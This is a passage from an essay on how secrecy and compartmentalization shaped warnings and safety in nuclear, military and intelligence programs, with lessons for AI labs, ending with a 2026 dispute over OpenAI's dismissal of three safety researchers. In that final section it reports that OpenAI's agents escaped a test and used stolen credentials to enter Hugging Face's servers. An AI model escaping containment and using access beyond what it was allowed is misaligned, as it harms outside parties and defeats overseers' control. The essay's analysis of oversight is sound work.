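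After the war, the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by about 18 months because nobody connected related facts that were held in different compartments. He was referring to the period before Groves took over, when Americans were slow to see that they could separate enough uranium for a bomb.

Nobody can rerun the project to check his figure. Lewis's history suggests another cause for part of the delay. Scientists in the United States had done little or no research on how neutrons spread through uranium until a British report reached them in 1941. Sharing information between compartments could not have supplied a result that nobody had yet worked out.

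Groves told a Senate committee in 1946 that scientists do better work the more they know about their own and related fields, but that military security mattered more. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history and guide for US officials who handle classified information, cites this testimony.

Compartmentalization also limited who could object to how the government used the bomb. In 1945 Szilard circulated a petition about its use against Japan. According to the Nuclear Museum, few people at any site knew enough about their own jobs to consider signing. An official then filed the petition as "Secret", and it never reached President Truman.

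Groves had long distrusted Szilard, one of the loudest critics of compartmentalization. In June 1943, security officials recommended ending their surveillance of him, but Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", according to the Department of Energy. Meanwhile, the people actually passing secrets from Los Alamos went undetected until after the war.

### What the spies learned

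At least three people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, gave the Soviets detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, supplied data that helped confirm what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches of parts for the explosives that compressed the bomb's core.

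The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years.

Stricter compartments would probably have reduced this loss without preventing it. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, so he would still have learned the most valuable secret at Los Alamos under a need-to-know rule. He had already spied in New York, where he worked on uranium separation. Greenglass spied even though Groves had kept his class of staff out of the colloquium. Open discussion must have helped Fuchs and Hall understand parts of the bomb they didn't work on, and made their reports more useful to Soviet scientists.

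Groves's compartments also leaked. George Koval, a soldier trained by Soviet military intelligence, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, a safety job that took him from building to building. He was a real instance of the disloyal reviewer in the earlier worked example.

Secrecy also had a striking success. German scientists mismeasured carbon's tendency to absorb neutrons and gave up on using it in reactors. American scientists measured it correctly and built their reactors with graphite, a form of carbon. Quist notes that they kept the measurement out of the journals, and the Germans never learned of their mistake during the war. American researchers were sending each other their unpublished results at the time, so the success came from secrecy toward outsiders and owed little to compartmentalization.

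Some people defend compartmentalization. According to the Library of Congress, the historian Stanley Goldberg credits Groves with dividing an enormous task into manageable pieces and reassembling them in less than three years. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), Diana Hollis, head of the laboratory's classification office, attributes the project's success to "a true classification culture". The project succeeded despite its compartments, and dividing up the work must have helped, but people can divide up work without keeping their parts secret from each other.

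Quist suggests that the compartments did so little damage because most of the world's leading experts in the field worked on the project, so information could still flow among the people best able to use it. AI experts, by contrast, are spread among rival firms that already keep methods from one another, so each firm that adds internal compartments divides a much smaller group.

The wartime evidence supports using Oppenheimer's arrangement for researchers, provided the controls around them are strong. It gives less support to sharing details that researchers don't need. The Oak Ridge case also shows that factory staff, whom even Oppenheimer's system left out, sometimes need to understand the physics as much as the physicists do.

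### Fifteen years of warnings from Sandia

Later weapons engineers had the clearances and expertise to recognize a danger, but some still struggled to get anyone to act. Sandia, another New Mexico laboratory, designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. By the early 1970s, its engineers had learned that a fire could defeat older safety devices. Charred circuit boards conducted electricity, so current might reach the detonators by an unintended route.

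The engineers' remedy combined a "strong link" and a "weak link". The strong link blocks the current unless it receives a unique signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon cannot work without the weak link, which fails early in a fire, before the heat can damage the strong link.

In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to government officials urging them to deal with the older weapons that aircraft carried. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) follows Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer who argued for this for years. New weapons had the new safety devices from 1977, but the Air Force was slow to spend money on older weapons and kept older nuclear missiles on bombers that stood ready for takeoff. In September 1980 one of these bombers caught fire in Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours while the wind blew the flames away from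 its weapons.

In June 1990, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles removed from bombers on alert. He acted after the heads of the weapons laboratories had testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* had reported on the danger.

The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. In its December 1990 report, the panel concluded that the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than experts had believed. Only about half the stockpile had Sandia's new safety system at the time.

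The officials who received Sandia's warnings were cleared to read them, and many did, so compartments were not the main obstacle. The officials had other uses for the money and doubted that such an accident would happen. Installing the devices only in new weapons was, in Westrum's terms, a local fix. Secrecy did make it easier to delay fitting them to older weapons, because citizens and most members of Congress couldn't press for a repair they had never heard of.

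The Drell panel overcame both problems. Its members had access to secret designs and enough expertise to judge them, and they reported to a committee that controlled funding. They also published a public version of their report. An AI company could give reviewers the same access but benefit much less from their work if they reported only to the managers who had ignored the original warning.

### Near-accidents that taught too little

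Military commands also had trouble learning from near-accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined false alarms and other dangerous incidents involving American nuclear forces.

On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The unit that normally told them about passing satellites had taken on other work during the crisis. Commanders learned that the alarm was false when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

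The operators lacked one of the two facts they needed because someone had reassigned the unit that supplied it, not because of secrecy rules. Whoever reassigned the unit probably hadn't thought about what would happen if a satellite appeared during a test.

Sagan complains that after a near-accident, units in different commands hid their mistakes from each other, so people elsewhere could not prepare for the same failure. He also identifies other obstacles to learning from these incidents. The facts are often ambiguous, people who fear blame write misleading reports, and powerful groups prefer explanations that suit their interests. These obstacles would remain even if everyone had full access to information, but secrecy makes them harder to overcome because fewer outsiders can challenge a convenient account.

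Defenders of the military's record can answer that no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan would reply that some of these incidents ended well through luck, and that an organization that counts them as successes will not fix what went wrong. His evidence supports that reply, but it can't show how many detonations, if any, only a more open system could have prevented.

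### Rivals as reviewers

Classified work also gets less criticism from other experts. Ordinary scientists publish their results, so anyone can look for mistakes. Quist warns that a secret report may reach only a few readers, none of whom has the right expertise. Need-to-know rules can stop researchers from discussing a problem even with a colleague in the same organization who has an equal clearance. Quist's example is the British navy's choice of a system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913. Both the candidates and the selection process were secret, and the navy picked the inferior system and suffered badly for it at the Battle of Jutland.

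The United States has a partial solution because it has two laboratories that design nuclear explosives, Los Alamos and Livermore, which was founded in 1952 as a rival. Scientists at each laboratory have the clearances and skills to examine the other's designs, and professional pride gives them a reason to do so thoroughly. Their judgment has mattered more since 1992, when the country stopped underground nuclear tests, the most direct way to settle arguments about whether a weapon works.

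In 2015 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a study of this system, *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*. Its committee found peer review at the laboratories generally healthy. It was more concerned that the laboratories lacked full design competitions, in which teams develop rival weapons from beginning to end. Without that experience, the next generation of reviewers may be less able to recognize a bad design.

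Sandia has no counterpart lab for most of its work, so it has more trouble finding reviewers who are both qualified and independent. Even scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore belong to a small profession with one main customer, and they may focus on information they already share, as groups did in the hidden-profile experiments.

AI companies would find this arrangement difficult to copy. The American government owns the secrets of both weapons laboratories, so it loses nothing when one learns from the other. AI companies compete for customers, and a reviewer from one could bring another's methods back to their own employer. The companies could review each other's safety arguments and test results with less risk, or have a cleared third party do the comparison.

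### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The most tragic failure to pass on a warning happened in the Soviet Union. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an international advisory group for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the case.

On November 30, 1975, part of a reactor core at the Leningrad power plant overheated while operators were bringing it back to power, and a fuel channel ruptured. The reactor was an RBMK, the type used at Chernobyl. The accident showed how unstable the design could be at low power with most of its control rods withdrawn. If more of the cooling water turned to steam, the reaction sped up, which produced still more steam.

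According to INSAG-7, the operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident because the organizations that ran Soviet reactors exchanged so little information. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that also made nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the ministry that supplied electricity.

A second warning came in 1983 from tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania. Control rods are supposed to slow a reaction, but each RBMK rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When rods entered the core from their highest position, the graphite displaced water and briefly increased the reaction near the bottom of the core. Under certain conditions, the emergency shutdown could therefore cause a power surge.

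On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl were running a test at low power with very few control rods in the core. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

Chernobyl's operators had a rule about the minimum number of control rods, but their instructions didn't make clear that breaking it could disable the reactor's emergency protection. They understood just enough to run the reactor on an ordinary day, and thought of the rule mainly as a way to control how power spread through the core. Feynman had told the colonel at Oak Ridge that people can't follow safety rules they don't understand.

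Secrecy explains only part of what went wrong. The warning from the Leningrad accident never reached the people at risk. After the Ignalina tests, however, the designers told other organizations about the result and proposed changes. The people who could have acted made too few changes, because experts widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Air Force responded to Sandia in a similar way.

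### Safety and security in the same plant

After Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisers popularized the term "safety culture" for an organization's habit of putting safety first. In such a culture, staff report their own mistakes and share what they learn with other plants. To guard against theft and sabotage, power plants also need a security culture, in which staff learn to limit what they reveal and to whom.

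INSAG-24, a 2010 IAEA report on how safety and security interact at nuclear power plants, addresses the conflict between them. Some of the conflict is physical, since a barrier that delays an intruder can also delay an operator who has to reach a valve in an emergency. They also conflict over information, since a safety engineer wants to tell other plants about a weakness that a saboteur might exploit.

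The report starts from the shared aim of safety and security, which is to protect people from radiation. It recommends that plants plan the two together, so that specialists in each field check how a proposed change would affect the other. The organization that operates the plant is responsible for both, and government regulators have to coordinate even if they belong to different agencies. Plants should be open about safety in general but withhold details that would help an attacker.

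These principles are sensible, but they leave the hard cases to the plant's operator. Suppose an engineer finds that two pumps share a power cable, and that losing both would leave the reactor without enough cooling. Engineers at other plants with the same design need to know this, but the information would also be useful to a saboteur. The operator could immediately tell those engineers which cable to check, and leave its location out of any public report until they had rerouted it.

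Nuclear reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, in response to Chernobyl. Its members inspect each other's plants and exchange reports on accidents and near-accidents, most of which they don't publish. They have a strong reason to take part, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. AI companies may come to see each other's accidents as a shared threat, but for now a rival's failure can also bring them customers.

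## Defense laboratories, submarines and intelligence agencies

Westrum's most detailed example of a generative culture is China Lake, a laboratory that designed secret weapons. The US Navy founded it in 1943 as the Naval Ordnance Test Station, on a fenced stretch of California's Mojave Desert. In the early 1950s its staff built the Sidewinder, a cheap missile that steers itself toward the heat of an enemy aircraft. Westrum (2022) called the project "a prime example of a generative system" in *Generative Organization*.

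### Open doors in the desert

The physicist William McLean started the Sidewinder missile project in the late 1940s. *Sidewinder* (1989), an Invention & Technology article by Westrum and Howard Wilcox, who took over from McLean, describes staff working late in a laboratory with its doors open and talking about the missile over back fences and at cocktail parties. McLean would listen to anyone's idea and have it tried. A technician, Sidney Crockett, thought of putting small notched wheels on the rear wings. The passing air spun the wheels, which kept the missile from rolling.

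News of failures also traveled fast, an example of good information flow in Westrum's sense. An engineer built a device that, within an hour of a test, turned 24 channels of radio signals from the missile's flight into one easily read photograph. By September 1953 the team had fired more than a dozen missiles without success, so Wilcox had two identical ones prepared. The photograph from the first showed that it had lost its target when the motor burned out, probably because some retaining pins had broken. The team put stronger pins in the second missile, and it passed within six inches of its target.

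*The Station Comes of Age*, Lawson's official Navy history of the base from 1959 to 1967, describes how the laboratory encouraged this. Scientists, machinists and military pilots worked close together, and project teams drew members from several departments. Staff had the right to transfer between departments. On one missile, a young engineer found a fault that a roomful of senior engineers had missed.

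People could also criticize the base itself. In 1969, when the base put up an attack aircraft with bombs as a monument, a researcher named Roger Peck wrote to the management newsletter to object. The editor checked with the commander, who "swallowed hard" and let him print the letter. Of the 25 readers who replied, 15 agreed with Peck, but the aircraft stayed.

### Secrets inside the fence

Lawson calls placing people and workshops side by side the "antithesis of compartmentalization". The phrase describes how China Lake organized its work, but the base still had internal secrets. Some staff spent nearly their whole careers on "black" projects, which they couldn't discuss even with their families. In The War Zone's *What It’s Like To Work Inside The Navy’s Secretive China Lake Weapons*, a courier hired in 1989 recalls a building by the airfield whose gate only people with special clearance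 could pass.

China Lake is therefore good evidence that a lab can keep secrets from outsiders and still have generative information flow inside. It is much weaker evidence about compartments, because the projects historians can describe are mostly the less secret ones. Lawson can't name some of the black projects, so outsiders can't compare how warnings traveled in them with how they traveled in the Sidewinder team.

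The team also kept secrets from its own superiors. China Lake had orders to test guided missiles, not to develop them, and the Navy wanted missiles guided by radar. McLean paid for the early work with discretionary funds and money meant for fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead. He called the work "Local Fuze Project 602" and later "Feasibility Study 567". The secrecy protected a good idea from officials who would probably have stopped it, but it also gave them less chance to find out if the idea was bad.

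The Air Force received worse information. An assistant secretary whom McLean and Wilcox had won over promised to commission a study and to tell the analysts what it should conclude. The Air Force then asked for proof that the missile worked above 50,000 feet. Pilots fired six Sidewinders at rockets and reported that all six had homed in on their targets. Months later, photographs showed that all six had missed, but the Air Force had already written its requirements for the missile. The missiles had been unstable at that height because they flew without Crockett's wheels. Nobody had hurried to investigate the good news, as with the jump in a test score at the hypothetical lab.

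The Sidewinder was still a great success in combat, and China Lake was highly regarded in the Navy. The base, called the Naval Weapons Center from 1967, reported that other Navy laboratories rated it the best of them in surveys in the 1970s. But one famous laboratory can't show how often its culture would work elsewhere, especially when much of the story comes from people who worked there or admired it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Sidewinder*, a review of Westrum's 1999 book on the project, notes that luck helped the missile survive several attempts to cancel it, and that Westrum doubted another government laboratory could work the same way today.

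China Lake's success was also in making weapons, which is different from preventing accidents. In July 1967 a Zuni rocket, which the laboratory had designed, fired by accident on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* and started a fire that killed 134 people. The ship was under its crew's control, so the fire is weak evidence about the laboratory's culture. China Lake later became a leader in making munitions less likely to explode in a fire, but only because the accident had created demand for them.

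### Why a manager may prefer not to know

McLean's disguised budgets fit a more general theory. Most research on innovation finds that openness inside an organization helps, yet secretive agencies have produced some very radical inventions. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) offers an explanation based on who takes the blame.

In their model, a researcher has a risky idea and a manager decides whether to use it. Both the early tests and the finished product could cause a scandal. Whoever authorizes a step takes most of the political damage from it, and the other person takes less. In an open agency, the researcher can't run early tests without the manager's knowledge, but in a secret agency the researcher can run them alone and go to the manager only if they succeed.

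Suppose the tests have a 10% chance of showing promise, and a promising product is worth 100 to each of them. Authorizing the tests costs 9, and authorizing the product costs 20. The person who didn't authorize a step pays a quarter of its cost.

| Who authorizes the tests | Expected value to the manager | Expected value to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, in an open agency | 0.1 × (100 − 20) − 9 = −1 | 0.1 × (100 − 5) − 2.25 = 7.25 |
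| Researcher, in a secret agency | 0.1 × (100 − 20) − 2.25 = 5.75 | 0.1 × (100 − 5) − 9 = 0.5 |

The manager rejects the researcher's idea in the open agency, but in the secret one the researcher goes ahead with it, and both expect to gain. This can happen even when the manager and researcher have exactly the same goals. The manager also has a reason not to look, even when looking takes no effort, because a manager who found out about the tests would have to stop them or take the blame for them.

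Joseph and Poznansky apply the model to two Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) projects, CORONA and MKULTRA. CORONA produced the first successful spy satellites. In MKULTRA, the agency searched for methods of mind control and gave people drugs without their consent. The CIA's inspector general was able to object to these experiments in 1963, ten years after the project began, because he had access to it.

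Secrecy of this kind protects risky ideas by hiding them from cautious managers, but it hides warnings from those managers too. A manager at an AI lab who learns that a model failed a safety test may have to delay its release. If the test took place in a compartment, the manager can later say that nobody expected them to know about it. A lab can reduce the temptation to stay ignorant by holding managers responsible for what they could have learned by asking.

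### Submarines after the *Thresher*

The US Navy's submarine force offers better evidence about safety. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which led the reactor to shut down. The crew then couldn't empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

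During the submarine's last stay in port, the shipyard had used ultrasound to test 145 of about 3,000 similar joints, and some 14% fell below the standard. If the rest were as bad, more than 400 joints were substandard. No secrecy rule had kept this warning from the people who could act on it, but the yard didn't test the other joints because it was under pressure to get the submarine back to sea.

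Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface in an emergency. Three groups share authority. A program manager controls the money and schedule. A separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only among those. A third group checks that the shipyard has built what the technical authority approved. The yard has to produce evidence for each critical part, such as a test record for a casting, because an engineer's assurance isn't enough.

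In the 48 years before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since 1963 it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which had not received SUBSAFE certification. Submarines improved in many other ways over the same period, so SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole decline in losses, but the decline is large enough to suggest that the program helped.

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, has a similar record, with more than 5,000 reactor-years of operation by 2003 and no reactor accident. Its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, received a pink carbon copy of everything his headquarters staff typed, including drafts, and read the copies every day. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories wrote to him directly, so their reports didn't have to pass through the managers they were writing about. Rickover was a cross-cleared reviewer,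 in the terms of the earlier worked example, and also had the authority to stop work.

In its 2003 report on the loss of the space shuttle, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up both programs as models for NASA. It praised Naval Reactors for reporting problems by more than one route and for insisting that people air minority opinions. If nobody there disagrees with a proposal, its managers have to look for objections themselves. Stasser and Titus found that a fact known to only one person often goes unmentioned in group discussion, and this rule addresses that weakness. At NASA, by contrast, the people who set technical requirements depended on the shuttle program for their budget. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for those requirements and approve any exceptions.

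Both Navy programs work under strict secrecy. Reactor designs are classified, and the Navy withheld most of the records of its *Thresher* inquiry from the public until a court ordered their release in 2020. Meanwhile, it taught the lessons of the accident to its own engineers every year. Like Los Alamos, the programs keep information from outsiders but share bad news internally. This arrangement can be very hard on outsiders, as it was for the families of the dead, who waited 57 years for documents.

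SUBSAFE still depends on honest records. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests of steel castings for submarine hulls. SUBSAFE's evidence requirements did not expose the fraud because the records looked right. Only someone with access to the raw results could detect it, and in 2017 a colleague noticed that someone had altered the test cards.

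An AI lab could copy the submarine program's separation of powers more easily than its technical standards. Submarine engineers know what a sound weld looks like and can refuse to certify a bad one. AI companies release new models every few months, and nobody has an equally good test for whether a model will behave safely. But a lab can already have someone who doesn't control the release date decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

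### The aircraft nobody could check

The A-12 Avenger II, a carrier-based stealth bomber, shows how the same Navy could fail when fewer people could see a program. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed in 1988 to develop it under a fixed price ceiling. It was a special-access program, so even people with high clearances needed individual approval to see it.

In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was on course. About five weeks later the contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule and exceed the contract's price ceiling. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, after the government had spent about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

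Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, investigated the program for the Secretary of the Navy. His report of November 1990 found that the contractors' own cost data had shown serious trouble for some time. A Navy cost analyst had correctly forecast a large overrun from the data, but the program manager reported a more hopeful figure. Special access had reduced the number of people who could review the program, so fewer could challenge that figure.

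Beach put most of the blame on incentives. Managers felt pressure to present their programs favorably, and people who reported bad news risked losing support for their programs. He called this an "abiding cultural problem" and expected it to cause similar failures elsewhere. Removing the compartment would have given the analyst's warning other ways to get out, but it wouldn't necessarily have saved the program, because the warning had already reached someone with the clearance and authority to pass it on.

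Secrecy may also have harmed the design. The contractors later claimed that the government had learned a good deal about building stealth aircraft from earlier secret programs and had not shared it with them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that no court could decide the question because a trial would risk exposing military secrets, so secrecy also prevented anyone from establishing in public whether it had contributed to the failure. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

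### When secrecy makes people candid

Secrecy can improve the flow of warnings when it protects the people who give them. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force usually runs two investigations. A safety board investigates first, to prevent another accident. It can promise witnesses that the Air Force will not make their statements public or use those statements to punish them. A second board then gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and the public record. It receives the physical evidence and other factual material from the first board but has to interview the witnesses again, without that promise.

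This arrangement is called safety privilege. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt can tell the safety board, which can have every similar aircraft checked that week. The Air Force keeps the mechanic's name and statement secret but tells everyone who flies or repairs the aircraft about the bolt. A compartment usually does the reverse, since colleagues may know who works inside it but not what that person has found.

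The Supreme Court upheld the privilege in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot, severely injured while ejecting from his plane, sued companies that had made parts of the ejection system. The companies asked for confidential statements from the safety investigation, and the Court ruled unanimously that the Air Force could withhold them.

The belief that witnesses would say less without the promise rests mainly on the judgment of military officials, because nobody has run an experiment that gives the promise to only some witnesses. The belief is plausible, and civil aviation relies on a similar bargain. Since 1976 NASA has run a system that accepts pilots' reports of mistakes, removes their names and publishes the lessons.

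Privilege also has drawbacks. Injured people and families may never learn what a witness admitted, and a military service could use the rule to hide its own failings. A second board limits this danger because it must explain the accident in public, using evidence that anyone can challenge. An AI company that promised confidentiality to staff who reported mistakes would need something similar, because otherwise it could use the privilege to hide an embarrassing incident.

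### Inventors under orders

Case studies can't show how much harm secrecy does on average. The economist Daniel Gross came closer by studying American patents from the Second World War. The patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

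Gross compared firms that had received secrecy orders in a technical field with firms that had not, and secret inventions with similar ones that had no orders. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), he finds that the affected firms shifted their patenting away from fields where they had received orders, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made it harder to bring inventions to market and held back later work that might have built on them.

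But the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. Officials chose the most sensitive inventions, which may have differed from the others in ways that no comparison can fully correct for. Gross also studied new inventions rather than warnings, and secrecy toward outsiders rather than between colleagues. The most relevant finding for an AI lab is that firms kept away from restricted fields for years after the restrictions ended. If a lab opens its compartments, its staff may likewise not start talking at once.

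### Intelligence agencies before and after 2001

American intelligence agencies have long argued about need-to-know. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, different people held facts that might have exposed part of the plot. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and that an associate, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't have the two men put on a watchlist until August 2001. Both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

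In late August, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in New York asked to join the search for Mihdhar. An analyst told him he couldn't, because rules separated criminal investigations from intelligence. He replied in an angry email that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission found in its 2004 report that the analyst had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have taken part. People had come to treat the rules as stricter than they were, which is a typical chilling effect.

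The commission criticized need-to-know because it depends on someone predicting who will need a piece of information, and on the assumption that a leak would do more harm than a failure to share. It also observed that officials could be punished for sharing too much but got little reward for sharing well.

It proposed that agencies write each report first in its most shareable form, leaving out how they had obtained the information. A reader who needed the details could request them, and the network would record the request.

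Congress created a Director of National Intelligence in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies, and the agencies opened many of their databases to one another. The State Department, for example, put many diplomatic cables on a network that the military used for secret information. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who had permission to use the network, copied more than 250,000 of the cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports to ordinary disks. Manning then gave the files to the website WikiLeaks.

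This disclosure happened after the agencies had adopted only half of the commission's plan, though it is often described as a consequence of sharing itself. Analysts in Iraq could open complete cables from embassies around the world, and nothing stopped one person from downloading thousands of them. Summaries, with requests logged and limited, would have given most analysts what they needed and exposed far less.

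Wider access didn't guarantee that anyone would connect the facts, either, just as permission to share wasn't enough for the students in the hidden-profile experiments. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Other reports mentioned a Nigerian whom al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing for an attack. On Christmas Day the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. A White House review concluded that analysts had access to the relevant information but failed to put it together.

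After Manning's disclosures, the State Department cut the military network's access to its cables, and the Pentagon restricted copying to disks. In October 2011 President Barack Obama ordered agencies that handle classified information to set up programs to detect insider threats. These measures didn't stop Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), who in 2013 gave journalists a large collection of documents about its surveillance. Snowden had been a system administrator, and because administrators maintain the computers, they can open files they have no need to read. In response, the NSA required two people for some administrator tasks and announced that it would replace most of its administrators with automated systems.

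Those last changes were well aimed because they restricted the people who could copy everything and left analysts free to discuss what they knew with each other. Cutting off a whole network from the cables was cruder, since it also shut out analysts who had used them properly.

Tighter security can also suppress warnings about security. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was found to have posted secret documents in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general reported that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. A few knew enough to be seriously worried, but they held back the full details because they feared security officials would overreact.

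## When sharing a safety concern is treated as a leak

Teixeira's colleagues feared that security officials would overreact to a report about him. An AI lab employee may fear the same reaction to a warning about a model, because such warnings often contain confidential information and sharing one can look like a leak.

How much sharing a safety concern looks like a leak depends on who receives it. A colleague in another compartment works for the same company and has promised to keep its secrets, so the likely harm is that one more employee knows one of them. An invited outsider, such as an evaluator, usually has a contract that allows access to only some information. Members of the public have promised nothing, and the company can't take back what they learn. Government officials may have a legal right to hear a warning, but they don't answer to the company either.

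Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator can become cautious with their own colleagues too. Suppose an engineer notices that a monitoring tool has missed some of an agent's actions, and the colleague who ought to know is also the evaluator's main contact. If the information reaches the evaluator, an investigator may later ask where it came from. The engineer can avoid that question by not telling the colleague, even though no rule forbids it.

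### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

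CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On October 9, OpenAI added that they had violated "clear policies" and committed a "significant breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, describes a memo in which an OpenAI research leader praised the three researchers' safety work and denied any retaliation. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

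The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. They wrote that they had not leaked the story about Astra's design to The Information and did not know who had. They said the story had hurt their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to designs that are hard to monitor.

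Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In the letter, he and the others say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies for it "in real time". They say he made every effort to follow those policies as they stood, and that METR's trust depended on close contact.

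Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable, which required many conversations with outsiders. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

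Wang, a program manager, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them from hers. She opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked again for the access to be removed.

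Wang's account involves no outsider. If it is complete, OpenAI dismissed her over a mistake she had reported herself, and her former colleagues now have a reason to hide their own mistakes. Von Braun gave his engineer a bottle of champagne for a similar admission. But OpenAI alleges a pattern of misconduct, so it may have evidence that Wang has left out or doesn't know about.

### Clear policies or unfinished ones

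OpenAI has not said what information it believes the researchers mishandled. It did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they had violated or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. It told Forlini that there had been a number of violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. As of October 11, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either side's account.

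The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear, and both could be partly right. A company can have a clear general rule against sending confidential material outside without approval, but not have settled whether its contact person needs approval for each message during an urgent investigation. To decide whether Korbak broke a rule, a reviewer would need the policies in force at the time, his messages, and a record of what his managers had approved. OpenAI should have all of these, and METR should have the messages it received.

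Some of the public evidence favors OpenAI. All three researchers had posted in September about safety or about slowing AI development, but 394 of the company's employees signed a petition on the same subject, so holding that opinion was very unlikely to be enough to get someone fired. OpenAI also has a good reason to enforce limits on what staff tell evaluators, because it will be less willing to let evaluators in if it can't rely on staff to respect those limits.

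Other evidence favors the researchers. OpenAI has not named a specific policy, and Korbak says he never received a written reason that he could dispute. Korbak and colleagues also mention rumors about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies and asked for their letter to circulate among staff, which would be an odd choice for people who feared scrutiny. None of this shows that they followed the rules. From public information, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or ordinary safety work.

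Employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private to protect the person or avoid a lawsuit, and a full explanation here might reveal the information OpenAI wants to protect. But the company could explain the rule without describing the breach. For example, it could tell staff that a contact person may answer an evaluator's questions about an incident but needs written approval to send internal documents. The researchers asked for such rules so that nobody "has to guess where the shifting lines now are". In the memo, the research leader agreed with their main recommendations, including open dialogue with outside safety researchers.

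### Why people stay well clear of a vague rule

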